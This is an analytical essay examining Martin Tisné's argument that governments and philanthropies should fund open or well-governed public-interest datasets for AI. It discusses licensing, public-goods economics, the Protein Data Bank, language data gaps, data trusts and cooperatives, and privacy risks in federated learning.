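# Martin Tisné's case for open public-interest datasets for AI training

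## Who Martin Tisné is and what he proposes

Martin Tisné is a philanthropic executive who has worked for about fifteen years on how governments and companies use data. He runs AI Collaborative, an initiative within eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. He also founded and chairs Current AI, a non-profit partnership launched in Paris in February 2025 to fund and build public interest AI. Public interest AI is built to meet social needs such as health or education, whether or not it earns a profit.

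Tisné proposes that governments, foundations and companies invest in the datasets that public-interest AI needs. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* reports an interview he gave to Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2025), on the eve of Current AI's launch. Tisné expected many of the new body's projects to create public datasets for building models, because he saw data, not computing power, as the bottleneck. Governments already hold some of this data but don't make it easy to access. They would have to create other datasets themselves, while protecting privacy, because the private sector cannot.

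A year later, in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay for Geopolitique.eu, he put more weight on trust. A model that might help cure breast cancer would need patients' treatment outcomes and probably their genetic data. Patients will share this data only if they believe that nobody will use it to set their insurance rates, judge their mortgage applications or threaten their jobs. No one would post some of the data he most wants to make available on the open web, so "open" has to mean something different for a patient's genome than for parliamentary minutes.

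### What a language model learns from

Training data is the text, images, recordings or measurements from which an AI model learns. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting a hidden word in a passage, usually the next one. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely next time. After billions or trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and much of the style of its training text. It is unlikely to learn a language or a body of specialist records that hardly appears in that text.

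This kind of training doesn't require hand-labeled text, so almost any text will do. In 2018 Google trained BERT, an influential early model, on about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The following year OpenAI trained GPT-2 on some eight million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and rated well. For GPT-3, in 2020, it took about 60 percent of the training mix from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name had been copying for more than a decade. Larger models kept improving with more text, and the web was the largest and cheapest source.

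Google described the data behind its T5 model, and Meta did the same for the first LLaMA. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) found that the leading companies had since stopped disclosing much about their training data. The paper lists copyright lawsuits as one of several reasons.

### Downloadable, openly licensed, well governed

People often call a dataset "open" when they mean only that they can download it. Baack and colleagues use more exact terms in a paper they wrote after a June 2024 meeting of 30 scholars and practitioners. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, held the meeting. Anyone can fetch a *downloadable* dataset, but its publisher makes no promise about the legal status of its contents. An *openly licensed* dataset comes with legal terms that let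 anyone use, change and share it, sometimes on conditions such as naming the source. A *replicable* dataset comes with enough documentation for an independent team to build something very close to it. Some well-known text collections differ in which of these terms apply to them.

| Collection | Others can rebuild it | Anyone can download it | Contents openly licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (as Google first released it), mC4 | Yes | No | No |
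| The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common Pile, Common Corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dolma, a collection from the research institute AI2, shows how easily people confuse these categories. Its open licence covers only the compilers' work in selecting and arranging the documents, and each document keeps the terms its own author set. Yet many users conclude from the licence that they may do as they like with the text. Conversely, anyone may legally copy the many public-domain books that Google has scanned, but researchers cannot get unrestricted bulk access to the scans.

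Governance is separate from licensing and access. A well-governed dataset has rules on who may use it and for what, someone responsible for applying them, and a way for the people whose data it contains to object. Baack and colleagues want dataset builders to let people state their preferences before training begins, plan for removing material on request, and ensure that contributors get something in return. They admit that this can conflict with openness. If people can withdraw their work at any time, two researchers who download a dataset a month apart may get different versions and be unable to check each other's results exactly.

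An open licence poses a harder problem, because it permits use for any purpose. A hospital that lets only cancer researchers use its records cannot release them under one, however well it looks after them. The data in Tisné's breast cancer example needs good governance and controlled access, and an open licence would remove that control. For a collection of old newspapers or parliamentary debates, an open licence may be enough.

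### Public goods

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to withhold from anyone. Any number of people can listen to a radio weather forecast, for example, and the station cannot keep it from anyone who owns a receiver.

Every dataset meets one condition for a public good: one person's use leaves no less for others, since copying a file leaves the original intact. Whether it meets the other, that nobody can be excluded, depends on how its holder releases it. A text collection that anyone can download from a public website is close to a pure public good, while medical records are not if a committee can refuse applicants access. Baack and colleagues call open datasets public goods because everyone can use them without reducing what is available to others.

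French officials used the term "public goods" more loosely for the AI Action Summit, the international meeting in Paris where Current AI began. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists "structured and accessible datasets" among AI public goods, along with open source tools and the training of future talent. A place on a training course is not a public good in the economist's sense, because if one student takes it, another goes without. The difference matters because economists have a standard argument that markets supply too few public goods, since people who do not pay benefit anyway. That argument applies to a freely downloadable speech collection, but not automatically to everything the organisers called a public good.

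### From open government to data rights

Tisné worked on transparency campaigns before he turned to AI. According to *Martin Tisné*, a biography published by the University of Colorado technology policy centre Silicon Flatirons, he co-founded Publish What You Fund, which presses donors to disclose their foreign aid, and the anti-corruption group Integrity Watch Afghanistan. He then set up and ran the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, an alliance of large funders of open government work.

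From that post he helped to create the Open Government Partnership, whose member governments commit to reforms that make them more transparent. Biographies for his speaking engagements credit him with founding it alongside the Obama White House. The partnership's own page, *Martin Tisné*, says only that he "helped found and set up" the body in 2010 and 2011. It adds that he held a civil society seat on the steering committee from 2011 to 2016.

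Tisné was clearly one of the people behind the International Open Data Charter, but the credit belongs to several institutions. In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, the club of large economies that then included Russia, signed a charter of five principles on publishing government data. Campaigners welcomed it but thought it could suit a wider range of countries. *International Open Data Charter* (2016), from the Spanish government's data portal datos.gob.es, traces the international version to a working group of the Open Government Partnership. It names as leaders the non-profits Omidyar Network and the World Wide Web Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre, and the governments of Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Tisné was Omidyar Network's director of policy, and the Web Foundation quoted him under that title in support of the charter. The Paris Peace Forum's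 *Martin Tisné*, another speaker's biography, says he initiated it, while the Open Data Charter's *Who We Are* lists him only as a former board member.

The open data movement holds that the state should publish its information by default. It argues that because this information is collected at public expense, people should be able to reuse it, both to check on officials and to build new things. Much of Tisné's later case about AI applies the same reasoning to model builders instead of journalists and app developers.

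The other tradition in his work starts from the person the data describes. In *Upholding our data & digital rights*, Tisné recounted how his team's priorities changed at Luminate, another organisation in the Omidyar group, where he led the work on data and digital rights. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the team added privacy to its earlier focus on open data, and two years later it took up public scrutiny of automated decisions. He conceded that the team had thought too much about individual rights and had underestimated the harm that data can do to whole groups. His example was Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. He argued that the damage to society was greater than the sum of the individual breaches of privacy. *It's time for a bill of data rights* (Tisne, 2018) had already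 rejected the idea that people should own their data, in favour of rights over how others use it.

These two traditions can conflict over a single record. A public register of home ownership helps reporters find a corrupt minister's villa, but it also helps a violent man find his ex-wife. An advocate of open data would publish the register and then look for exceptions, while an advocate of data rights would first ask how publishing it could harm the people listed.

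*Openness and Privacy*, an essay Tisné posted to mailing lists in June 2015, addressed the conflict between the two aims. It called for a single policy framework to replace the division between freedom of information laws and data protection. Tisné expected this to give the two camps some common objectives, but not to end the tension between them. Marc Rotenberg (2015) replied under the same title for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. He saw no inconsistency between transparency and privacy, since both protect individuals and hold powerful organisations to account. But he objected to open data itself, which he thought "transfers power and knowledge from individuals to corporations". The open data developer Josh Tauberer (2015), also replying under that title, found Tisné's comparison of open data to privacy a little exaggerated but insightful. He described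 them as very different techniques for dealing with similar problems, such as an unequal distribution of power.

Rotenberg's objection has grown stronger with AI. A free dataset is most useful to those with the computers and engineers to exploit it, and the community that supplied the data seldom has them. Tisné could answer with Tauberer's framing, but he would have to show, for each dataset, that releasing it shifts power towards the public. Later in 2015, Tisné (2015) wrote in *The revolution will be open* that discussions of a "data revolution" in tracking the United Nations' development goals usually included calls for open data, but that the role of openness was still unclear.

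### Envoy in Paris and founder of Current AI

Tisné became chief executive of AI Collaborative in November 2023 after serving as vice president of Luminate, according to his biography at Geopolitique.eu. The Paris Peace Forum describes the new organisation's stated purpose as helping to regulate AI on democratic principles and giving the public a voice in that regulation, and its description does not include datasets.

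Tisné's proposals became prominent as France prepared for the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. He was responsible for public interest AI as one of five thematic envoys who worked alongside the president's special envoy, Anne Bouverot. His contact group of more than 200 people had met three times before the organisers issued the press kit.

The AI Action Summit press kit's section on public interest AI describes three problems with the path AI was taking. Inequality would grow between those who control AI and those who use it. Progress would be confined to a few private companies, leaving countries without leverage over a critical technology. Society would miss chances to solve problems such as cancer because public interest projects were scattered and data was scarce. The press kit proposed a global platform to incubate public interest AI and develop shared data, open models and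 forms of citizen participation that any state or organisation could reuse. Access could be open or controlled, depending on the resource.

Tisné wrote that the choices AI models inspire can affect how many women find work, whether researchers discover treatments for incurable diseases, and how equal people's opportunities are. He called these choices collective and concluded, "To realize the potential of artificial intelligence, society must remain in control." By control he meant that the public should have a say over what AI is for and who benefits. This political meaning differs from the one used by AI safety researchers, who mean the technical problem of keeping a powerful system within its operators' intentions.

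The section states aims but gives no evidence for any of the three problems. Scarce data is also less prominent in it than in Tisné's interview with Kahn, appearing as one of two causes of one problem. More data would not by itself reduce a few companies' dominance of the industry, and those companies might even be the quickest to use it.

Current AI launched on the summit's second day. Its announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), names Tisné as founder and puts data first among three areas of work, ahead of openness and accountability. Tisné was then also the French government's envoy and the head of AI Collaborative, and both the government and AI Collaborative were funding Current AI. The calls for better public data in the press kit, from AI Collaborative and from Current AI therefore largely repeat one man's view, and their agreement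 adds little evidence for it.

He now chairs Current AI's board, according to Geopolitique.eu. Ayah Bdeir, who previously ran Mozilla's AI strategy, is its chief executive, as The Next Web reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026). She was also one of the main contributors to the paper by Baack and colleagues on how to build open datasets.

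## Why he thinks the data is missing

Tisné was talking to Kahn specifically about *public goods* in AI when he called data the bottleneck. Much of the data people would want for a model that helps cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Companies building the largest general-purpose models need more than data. The Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* (2026) lists enormous concentrations of computing power and a large user base that generates feedback, along with proprietary data.

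Tisné accepts this exception in his Geopolitique.eu essay. He wrote that governments are obsessed with computing power because of scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as their makers use more data, more computing and larger models. He thinks these laws matter mostly at the frontier. For most uses tied to a particular place or public service, he argued, a project needs "a certain amount of compute" but, more importantly, investment in data and open source. He added that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled roughly every two years for a decade, while ways of sharing data that people trust had "largely plateaued". That comparison shows that computing has advanced faster than data sharing, but not which one a given project will run short of first, since chips can get cheaper every year and still cost more than a university can pay.

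He also told Kahn that Current AI would support smaller models built for specific uses. Developers can check these models for bias more easily, and they tend to use less energy. Tisné did not explain the link to data, but a small model for reading chest scans, for example, needs modest computing power and a great many scans, so the scans become harder to get than the computing power.

Other researchers add that the supply of open data is shrinking. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) cites Stefaan Verhulst, who describes a "data winter" in which institutions make less data available for reuse. It also cites the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that has documented a decline in the data AI developers can freely use. A shrinking supply would probably hurt small projects most, since large companies can buy licences.

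### Whether models are becoming interchangeable

By February 2026 Tisné had a second argument. He wrote that AI models of comparable ability were becoming commodities, meaning that buyers treat them as interchangeable. He made an exception for the most advanced models, but for most public interest uses he thought the choice of model mattered less than the product built on it. To build such products, countries would need good local data and off-the-shelf tools.

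One way to check this is to measure how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of many benchmarks, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The average gap in score was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

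These figures support Tisné's limited claim. If the best closed models could do a job well in the summer of 2026, a health ministry can probably download a model that does it now. The figures don't show that all models are alike. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep taking on more valuable tasks, and its author still pays for closed models. General benchmarks are also weak evidence that two models are interchangeable in Igbo or on a hospital's records.

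The inference that cheap models make data the scarce resource is weaker. If anyone can get a good model, the advantage goes to whoever has the other things that are still hard to get. Those may include local data, but they may also be engineers, or the money to run the model for millions of people. Tisné himself placed the value in products and services, which require more than data.

### Why companies might leave a dataset unmade

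Kahn's article does not explain why the private sector could not create some of the datasets Tisné wants, but one possible explanation is the standard argument about public goods. A dataset costs a lot to make and almost nothing to copy, so a company that makes one and gives it away pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose recording and transcribing enough speech in some language costs $1 million, and ten companies would each gain $300,000 from having the dataset. Together they would gain $3 million, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $700,000, and each does better by waiting for another to pay. In general, a dataset is worth making if its users' total gains exceed its cost, but a company acting alone will make and release it only if its own gain does. Releasing the dataset may also help competitors, which lowers the company's gain.

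The company could sell access instead. At $150,000 a copy, sales to the other nine would more than cover the cost. But a university that could pay only $5,000 would go without, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Selling access can therefore fund a dataset but still exclude many of the people Tisné wants to reach.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Tisné did not set out the costs and gains of a dataset. He comes closest to it in a passage about software in the 2026 essay. He wrote that the largest corporate users will fund the most prominent open source AI projects, while volunteers maintain almost all the less visible components those projects depend on. He also wanted states to shape markets so that anyone could get the tools and data to build models.

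The reconstruction also explains only some of the missing data. It accounts for recordings that nobody has made because no single buyer would gain enough, but not for hospital records, which already exist because hospitals need them to treat patients. Outsiders cannot use those records mainly because of privacy and consent, and more money for collection would not change that. The argument also allows for exceptions, since a company big enough to gain more than a dataset's full cost will pay for it alone and may even give it away.

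### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank is the best-known public dataset to have made an AI breakthrough possible. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and that shape determines what the protein does in the body. Working out one shape by experiment can take years. A group of scientists set up the archive in 1971 with seven structures. It held 251,806 entries on 1 April 2026, according to RCSB PDB (2026), its American data centre.

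Governments paid for most of the Protein Data Bank's upkeep. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports that American federal agencies have funded the archive continuously since it began and have committed $49.4 million to the American centre through 2028. Public bodies and charities support its partners in Europe and Asia. More than 60,000 scientists have contributed structures without charge.

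In *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, Berman and Burley (2025) worked out what this costs. Helen Berman co-founded the archive and Stephen Burley directs its American centre, so they have an interest in showing the archive's value, but they based their figures on the centre's budget.

| Item, 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Checking and archiving one new structure | about $420 |
| Keeping one structure for a year | about $10 |
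| Serving one visitor to the website | about 30 cents |
| Replacing all 214,070 structures | about $21 billion |

The replacement cost is nearly $100,000 per structure, more than 200 times the cost of archiving one. Research budgets had already paid for producing the data, which was by far the largest expense. A funder who wants a similar archive in a field where nobody has done the experiments would have to pay for those too.

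Depositing a structure in the archive was voluntary at first, and this was not enough to fill it. By the 1980s, scientists feared that valuable data would disappear, so they petitioned for a rule that nobody could publish a structure without depositing it. An international union of crystallographers issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals and many funders came to require deposits. This dealt with the free-rider problem directly, because scientists who wanted credit for a publication had to share their data.

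Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, then trained AlphaFold2 on the archive. In 2020 the system predicted protein shapes from their chemical sequences, often about as accurately as experiments. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who had used the archive to design new proteins. The later *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* lists only free public sources for its scientific training data. In return, the public got the open AlphaFold database, which has grown to more than 214 million predicted structures and has had over two million users, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026).

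Dorothy Chou and Zoë Brammer of Google DeepMind reach a similar conclusion to Tisné's in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*. They call for similar public archives in genomics, materials science and climate research, with licences that let start-ups build commercial products on them. Their employer would be among the first to benefit. The Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026) sides with the scientists who supplied the structures and "never got a nickel".

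AlphaFold is weaker evidence that data is the bottleneck than its admirers suggest. It needed good public data, but anyone could download the archive, and researchers had tried for decades to predict protein structures from it. The archive was growing all that time, but the last things missing were a better method and the engineers and computers to apply it, which DeepMind added in 2020.

For AlphaFold 3, data did become the limit. Drug companies want to know how proteins bind to potential medicines, and the public archive contains too few examples. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, quoting a news report, describes a consortium of pharmaceutical companies that planned to train its own model on thousands of structures its members hold privately. Companies can sometimes overcome a data shortage this way, but each member had already paid for its structures,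 and pooling them for a joint model does not give outsiders the data.

### Languages with data but few models

The economic argument seems to fit underrepresented languages, which have too little digital text or speech for AI systems to handle them well. Many developers, schools and clinics could use a good speech collection in such a language, but few could pay for one.

The gap in AI resources between languages is large and growing. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish them, using snapshots from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. A model's presence shows that someone worked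 on a language, but not that the model works well. As a check, they also counted the languages that published benchmarks cover and found a similar concentration.

Among languages that have any models, the number of speakers explains only about 30 percent of the variation in how many models they have. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, has ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers. According to the paper, Microsoft offered translation into Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in 2013, before any machine translation system covered Somali or Igbo.

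Occhini and colleagues identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models each but appear ready for more. This complicates Tisné's argument, because if the data exists, something else is holding these languages back. They point to developers' preference for standard or prestigious varieties, and to large companies' multilingual products, which make investment in community projects look unnecessary.

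But the standard for "ready" is low. In a summary, CHIA (2026), the lead researcher's centre at Cambridge, describes the 597 languages as having "solid data foundations". The paper's own description is more cautious. For some languages the foundation is web text or a translation of the Bible, and for others it is a grammar or an archive of field recordings. A project can start with such material, but a model trained on little except scripture will not be much use to a nurse.

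Elsewhere the shortage of data is clearer. Darija, the Arabic that most of Morocco's roughly 40 million people speak, has little digital text, although its speakers have the internet access and economic conditions that AI development needs. A public collection of everyday speech could help considerably. Across all the languages, Occhini and colleagues found that existing AI resources and social conditions each helped predict how many models a language has. This suggests that data matters but is not enough by itself. The finding does not prove that more data leads to more models, because developers interested in a language also produce data for it.

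The economic argument also works less well for the smallest languages. It applies when a dataset is worth more than it costs, but the gains are too spread out for any one company to pay for it. For a language with 500 speakers, the total commercial gains may be less than the cost. The case for funding the dataset then rests on fairness or preserving a culture, which are good reasons but separate from the economic argument. Public support seems to help. Inari Saami and other small languages of Finland have unusually many models for their size, which the paper attributes to European Union support for minority languages.

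### What open collections already supply

Non-profits and companies have published a good deal of training data without waiting for governments. The Common Pile, which EleutherAI released in June 2025, holds eight terabytes of open text from thirty sources, more than half of it computer code. Its compilers checked licences work by work, partly to catch copyrighted texts reposted under a false open licence. Common Corpus, another large open collection, relies on the licence declared for each source as a whole. Also in June 2025, Harvard's law library released Institutional Books, nearly a million public-domain volumes from the university's collection.

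EleutherAI also trained a model called Comma on the Common Pile to see whether open text was good enough. On standard benchmarks it matched Llama 2, a Meta model of similar size that was two years old by 2025. Open Future treats this as initial proof that open data can produce models as good as those trained on other data, but warns that benchmarks reveal little about usefulness. The result shows that openly licensed text can support a competent small model, but it doesn't show that such text can replace everything the leading companies use.

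These collections mostly gather existing text that someone could lawfully copy. They contain no patient outcomes. Both the Common Pile and Institutional Books lean heavily towards English. FineWeb2, a collection of filtered web text, covers over 1,000 languages, but very unevenly. It has about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Russian but 25 billion of Hindi, which has more speakers.

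Better selection of existing text can make up some of the difference. In DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), researchers trained small models on equal parts English and one of thirteen other languages. In one version, they took the text at random from public collections. In another, they curated only the English half by filtering it, choosing the most useful documents and adding rephrased versions. Scores in the other language rose by an average of 3.9 percent over the random version, with gains in every language except Bengali. When they also curated the other half with methods suited to each language, the average gain reached 16.9 percent.

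DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had a commercial reason to find large gains, but the comparison was otherwise demanding because the public collections had already been heavily filtered and the models differed only in their data. DatologyAI also found that its models matched strong public rivals using between a tenth and a quarter of the computing power. This supports Tisné's view that better data can substitute for computing power.

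The experiment gives less support to his view that the world needs new datasets, because every gain came from text that was already public. But it cannot settle the matter for the languages he worries about most, since even Hindi, which had the fewest tokens of the thirteen languages, had 25 billion to choose from. Curation works by discarding text, and a language whose only texts are a Bible and a dictionary has none to spare. Curation also cannot supply information that nobody recorded, such as the outcome of a treatment. The tests covered school and academic questions and reading comprehension, so they did not show whether a model could answer questions about how people in a region farm or describe their symptoms.

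Some companies pay for new data collection too. In June 2026 the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, announced a five-year consortium with Google DeepMind, supported by Google's philanthropic arm, to generate large genomic datasets for training AI. Microsoft funds data for underrepresented languages through its LINGUA grants. Both are consistent with the economic argument, since a company that large may gain enough from better data to justify paying for it. But such a company will choose the data that suits its own plans, which leaves public funders to pay for the datasets that no large company needs.

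Rotenberg's objection that open data shifts power to corporations also applies to free training data, but both companies and universities have used the Protein Data Bank. Berman and Burley report that the ten organisations with the most patents mentioning the archive in 2017 included four American universities alongside drug, biotechnology and farming companies. The archive's American website had visits from about 8.2 million internet addresses in 2023. Free data can be worth providing even if it enriches a large company, as long as many others who could not have paid for it also use it.

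Harvard restricts access to Institutional Books. Users must give their contact details and agree not to use the collection commercially or pass it on, even though the books are in the public domain. Open Future sees this as a way to make the largest AI companies negotiate and give something in return for access. But the same terms apply to small companies, such as a three-person company in Nairobi that wants to sell a reading app.

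## How he thinks the data should be governed

Tisné developed his views on governance years before he began asking for datasets, when his aim was to stop companies from misusing data rather than to help anyone share it. In 2018, a popular proposal for preventing misuse was to let people own their data. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier supported it, and the heads of Facebook and Apple had said similar things.

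Tisné thought giving people ownership of their data would not work, because one person's data is of little use to an insurer until the insurer combines it with similar data from thousands of others. The insurer can then sort people into groups, such as "heavy smoker with a drink habit", and treat them accordingly. A person who owns her record can still be sorted unfairly. Hiding the record doesn't help much either, since the insurer can guess its contents from other people's records.

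Tisné wanted a bill of data rights. He gave three examples: security against unreasonable surveillance, a ban on secretly manipulating people's behaviour, and a ban on unfair discrimination based on data. These rights would limit how data may be used, whoever holds it.

### Why individual consent fails

In *The Data Delusion* (2020), a paper for Luminate, Tisné extended this objection to individual consent. European data protection law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018, mostly gives rights to the individual whose data an organisation uses, but companies make money from patterns across many people. By his figures, Facebook earned about $10 from each daily user in 2018, but its net income was $22 billion. Once enough people have joined, the company can also predict a good deal about someone who refuses to join. Tisné concluded that other people's data affects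 a person more than data about that person does.

The paper separates harms by how easily a victim can trace them. If an employer rejects an applicant because of her recorded age, she can often see what happened, and the law protects her. Harm by inference is harder to see. Researchers once used photos from a dating website to develop algorithms meant to guess people's sexuality from their faces. Such an algorithm could do great harm to a stranger it labels gay, even though the people in the photos might suffer nothing. Tisné also described harm from optimisation, as when YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards more extreme videos. Data protection law is poorly suited to inference and optimisation because it focuses on cases where a particular organisation wronged a particular person.

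He compared the problem to carbon dioxide emissions, where a neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect a person more than her own emissions do. GDPR claims must centre on someone who suffered harm. He likened this to allowing a case about a whole country's emissions only if they provably harmed one individual.

The comparison explains why refusing consent achieves little, but it is a poor guide to the remedy. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever produced it, so governments try to reduce the total. A medical record can help researchers find a treatment or help an insurer turn someone away, so restricting harmful uses makes more sense than collecting less. Tisné could therefore ask for more health data later without contradicting himself.

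Tisné proposed a Public Interest Data Bill. It would require companies and governments to assess how a high-risk algorithm affects different groups, and to publish the results before using it. The public would have a say at that stage, and organisations as well as individuals could demand information. Regulators would get enough money and power to punish violations. According to Tisné, half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts.

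The bill would make companies and governments open up the data behind high-risk algorithms, which fits badly with his later plans. A model that recommends cancer treatments would probably count as high-risk, and publishing its training data would expose the patients. The paper also calls for audits, and an auditor could inspect such data in confidence, but Tisné did not exempt sensitive records from disclosure.

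Mariana Valente and Francisco Brito Cruz of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, responded in *a new balance for data protection*, which Luminate published. They agreed that the harm is collective, and added that Brazil already protects "collective and diffuse interests" in environmental and consumer law. They were less sure about the phrase "public interest", because it is so broad that it gives officials a lot of discretion, which is dangerous where business interests have captured the government. Tisné's insistence on public participation partly answers this concern. A law that banned specific uses, such as setting insurance premiums from research data, would leave officials less to interpret.

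In a 2021 article for MIT Technology Review, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, Tisné proposed two ways to protect people collectively. One was the collective lawsuit, which lets many people with small losses sue together. The European Parliament had just passed a measure requiring all 27 member states to allow such suits, and Tisné noted that they can force a company to change its practices as well as pay damages. The other was to build on France's 2016 Digital Republic law, which lets anyone request the source code of the systems that public bodies use for administrative decisions. An advocacy group can make such a request without first finding a victim.

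*Big Tech is trespassing on privacy*, a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Tisné's objection to Google's promise not to share health data from Fitbit wearables with advertisers. He considered the promise a distraction because Google could still profit by using the combined data to predict people's health.

Lawsuits and source-code requests can expose or punish misuse. They don't give a cancer researcher access to any records.

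### Data trusts, cooperatives and commons

Tisné addressed the problem of access in his February 2026 essay for Geopolitique.eu. Experts were debating data trusts and other forms of data stewardship (managing data on behalf of the people it comes from or affects), but he wrote that "few if any have reached the scale needed to make an impact". He called for investment in technology that separates the data from the model, and in governance that people sharing their data would trust.

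In the essay, Tisné mentions data trusts and privacy-preserving access, but not cooperatives or commons. He had come across cooperatives earlier, as one of 18 members of the working group behind the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), a British report that compares cooperatives with trusts.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who decides on access | What a model developer receives | Main weakness |
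|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Usually whoever holds it already | An independent trustee | Access on terms the trustee negotiates | Unclear legal basis and funding |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative | Its members, usually with one vote each | Data under the members' licence | Too few people join |
| Data commons | A steward, such as a foundation or research body | The steward, under the community's rules | A free copy, or access after approval | Depends on the steward; large companies may benefit most |
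| Privacy-preserving access | The original holder, such as a hospital | The holder, unless a trust or other body decides | A trained model or statistics, but no records | Models can reveal who is in the data |

A data trust borrows from English trust law, under which one person manages property for another's benefit. Patients would give a trustee the benefit of their legal rights over their records, such as the right to obtain copies or have the records erased. The trustee would bargain with developers for all the patients at once and would owe them undivided loyalty. If patients challenged its conduct in court, the trustee would have to prove that it had been loyal.

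European law may not let people delegate their data rights to a trust. In *Data protection beyond data rights*, Duncan (2023) wrote that the GDPR and the EU's Data Governance Act prohibit such delegation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group thought a patient could get round this by keeping the right but holding it for the trustee's benefit. The law could change, because the European Commission has proposed repealing the Data Governance Act as a separate law.

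A trustee may also represent people who want different things. A woman with advanced cancer may want as many laboratories as possible to see her records, while a healthy woman with a family history of the disease may worry more about insurance. Duncan warned that such conflicts could limit how far trusts can grow. The working group imagined several trusts with different policies for people to choose from, but each would then have fewer members and therefore less bargaining power.

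Duncan's example of a functioning data trust is at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital network. It governs how the network's hospitals and clinics share information with one another and with outside partners, which is quite different from letting patients choose their own trustee.

Members of a cooperative pool their data and control it themselves. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, wrote a licence for health data with the public's help. Researchers may use members' data only for non-commercial health and social studies, and must share the results for free. The cooperative anonymises the data first, and members can change their terms or withdraw at any time. These conditions address many of the fears that Tisné attributes to patients, but they would also exclude a drug company with a promising treatment.

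The working group found little evidence that cooperatives could grow large. People have to hear about one, trust it and find time to take part. The Good Data, a British cooperative that sold members' anonymised browsing data and lent part of the proceeds to social projects, closed after attracting too few members. Google had also rejected its software from the Chrome web store. Health data might draw more people, since patients have a stronger reason to help than web users do, but Salus had run only small studies by 2021.

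A data commons is a shared pool with rules on who may use it and how. Unlike a cooperative, it doesn't have to add or remove data as members join or leave. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, a white paper for Open Future, want such pools to share as much as possible while keeping the restrictions that people's rights require. Wikipedia can be open to everyone, and so can Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings, although a voice is personal data. UK Biobank, which holds biomedical data for health research, gives access only to researchers it approves.

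Tarkowski and Warso share some of Rotenberg's worry about open data. They argue that openness can challenge concentrated power but can also strengthen it, because the richest companies are often best able to use what others share. The rules of a commons can address this by returning some of the value to contributors.

It is less clear that existing data commons give people much control. Duncan left commons out of his comparison because most of those he found existed to give scientists data, not to strengthen the rights of the people the data describes. Access controls can also fail. Martland (2026), in *Rethinking healthcare data governance*, reports that a recent breach at UK Biobank caused alarm in the medical sector.

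### Learning from records without seeing them

Privacy-preserving access lets a model or researcher learn from data without seeing or copying the personal records. In federated learning, for example, a coordinator sends the same model to several hospitals, and each hospital trains it on its own patients' records, which stay at the hospital. The hospitals send back the resulting changes in the model's internal numbers, and the coordinator combines them and sends out the improved model for another round.

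Researchers have already applied federated learning to breast cancer, the disease Tisné chose as his example. In *privacy preserving machine learning to protect health data*, the medical AI company Owkin describes using it to predict how patients respond to treatment. Owkin sells this technology, and predicting who will respond to an existing drug is far from curing the disease. Still, the project suggests that hospitals can build such a model together without pooling their records.

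A trained model can reveal information about patients even if nobody sees their records. TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026) describes a study in Nature by Moritz Knolle and colleagues, who attacked models trained on seven medical datasets. A model tends to respond differently to records it was trained on. An attacker who has stolen a woman's blood test can use this difference to find out whether a cancer model was trained on it. If it was, she is more likely to have had cancer, even though the test alone doesn't show that.

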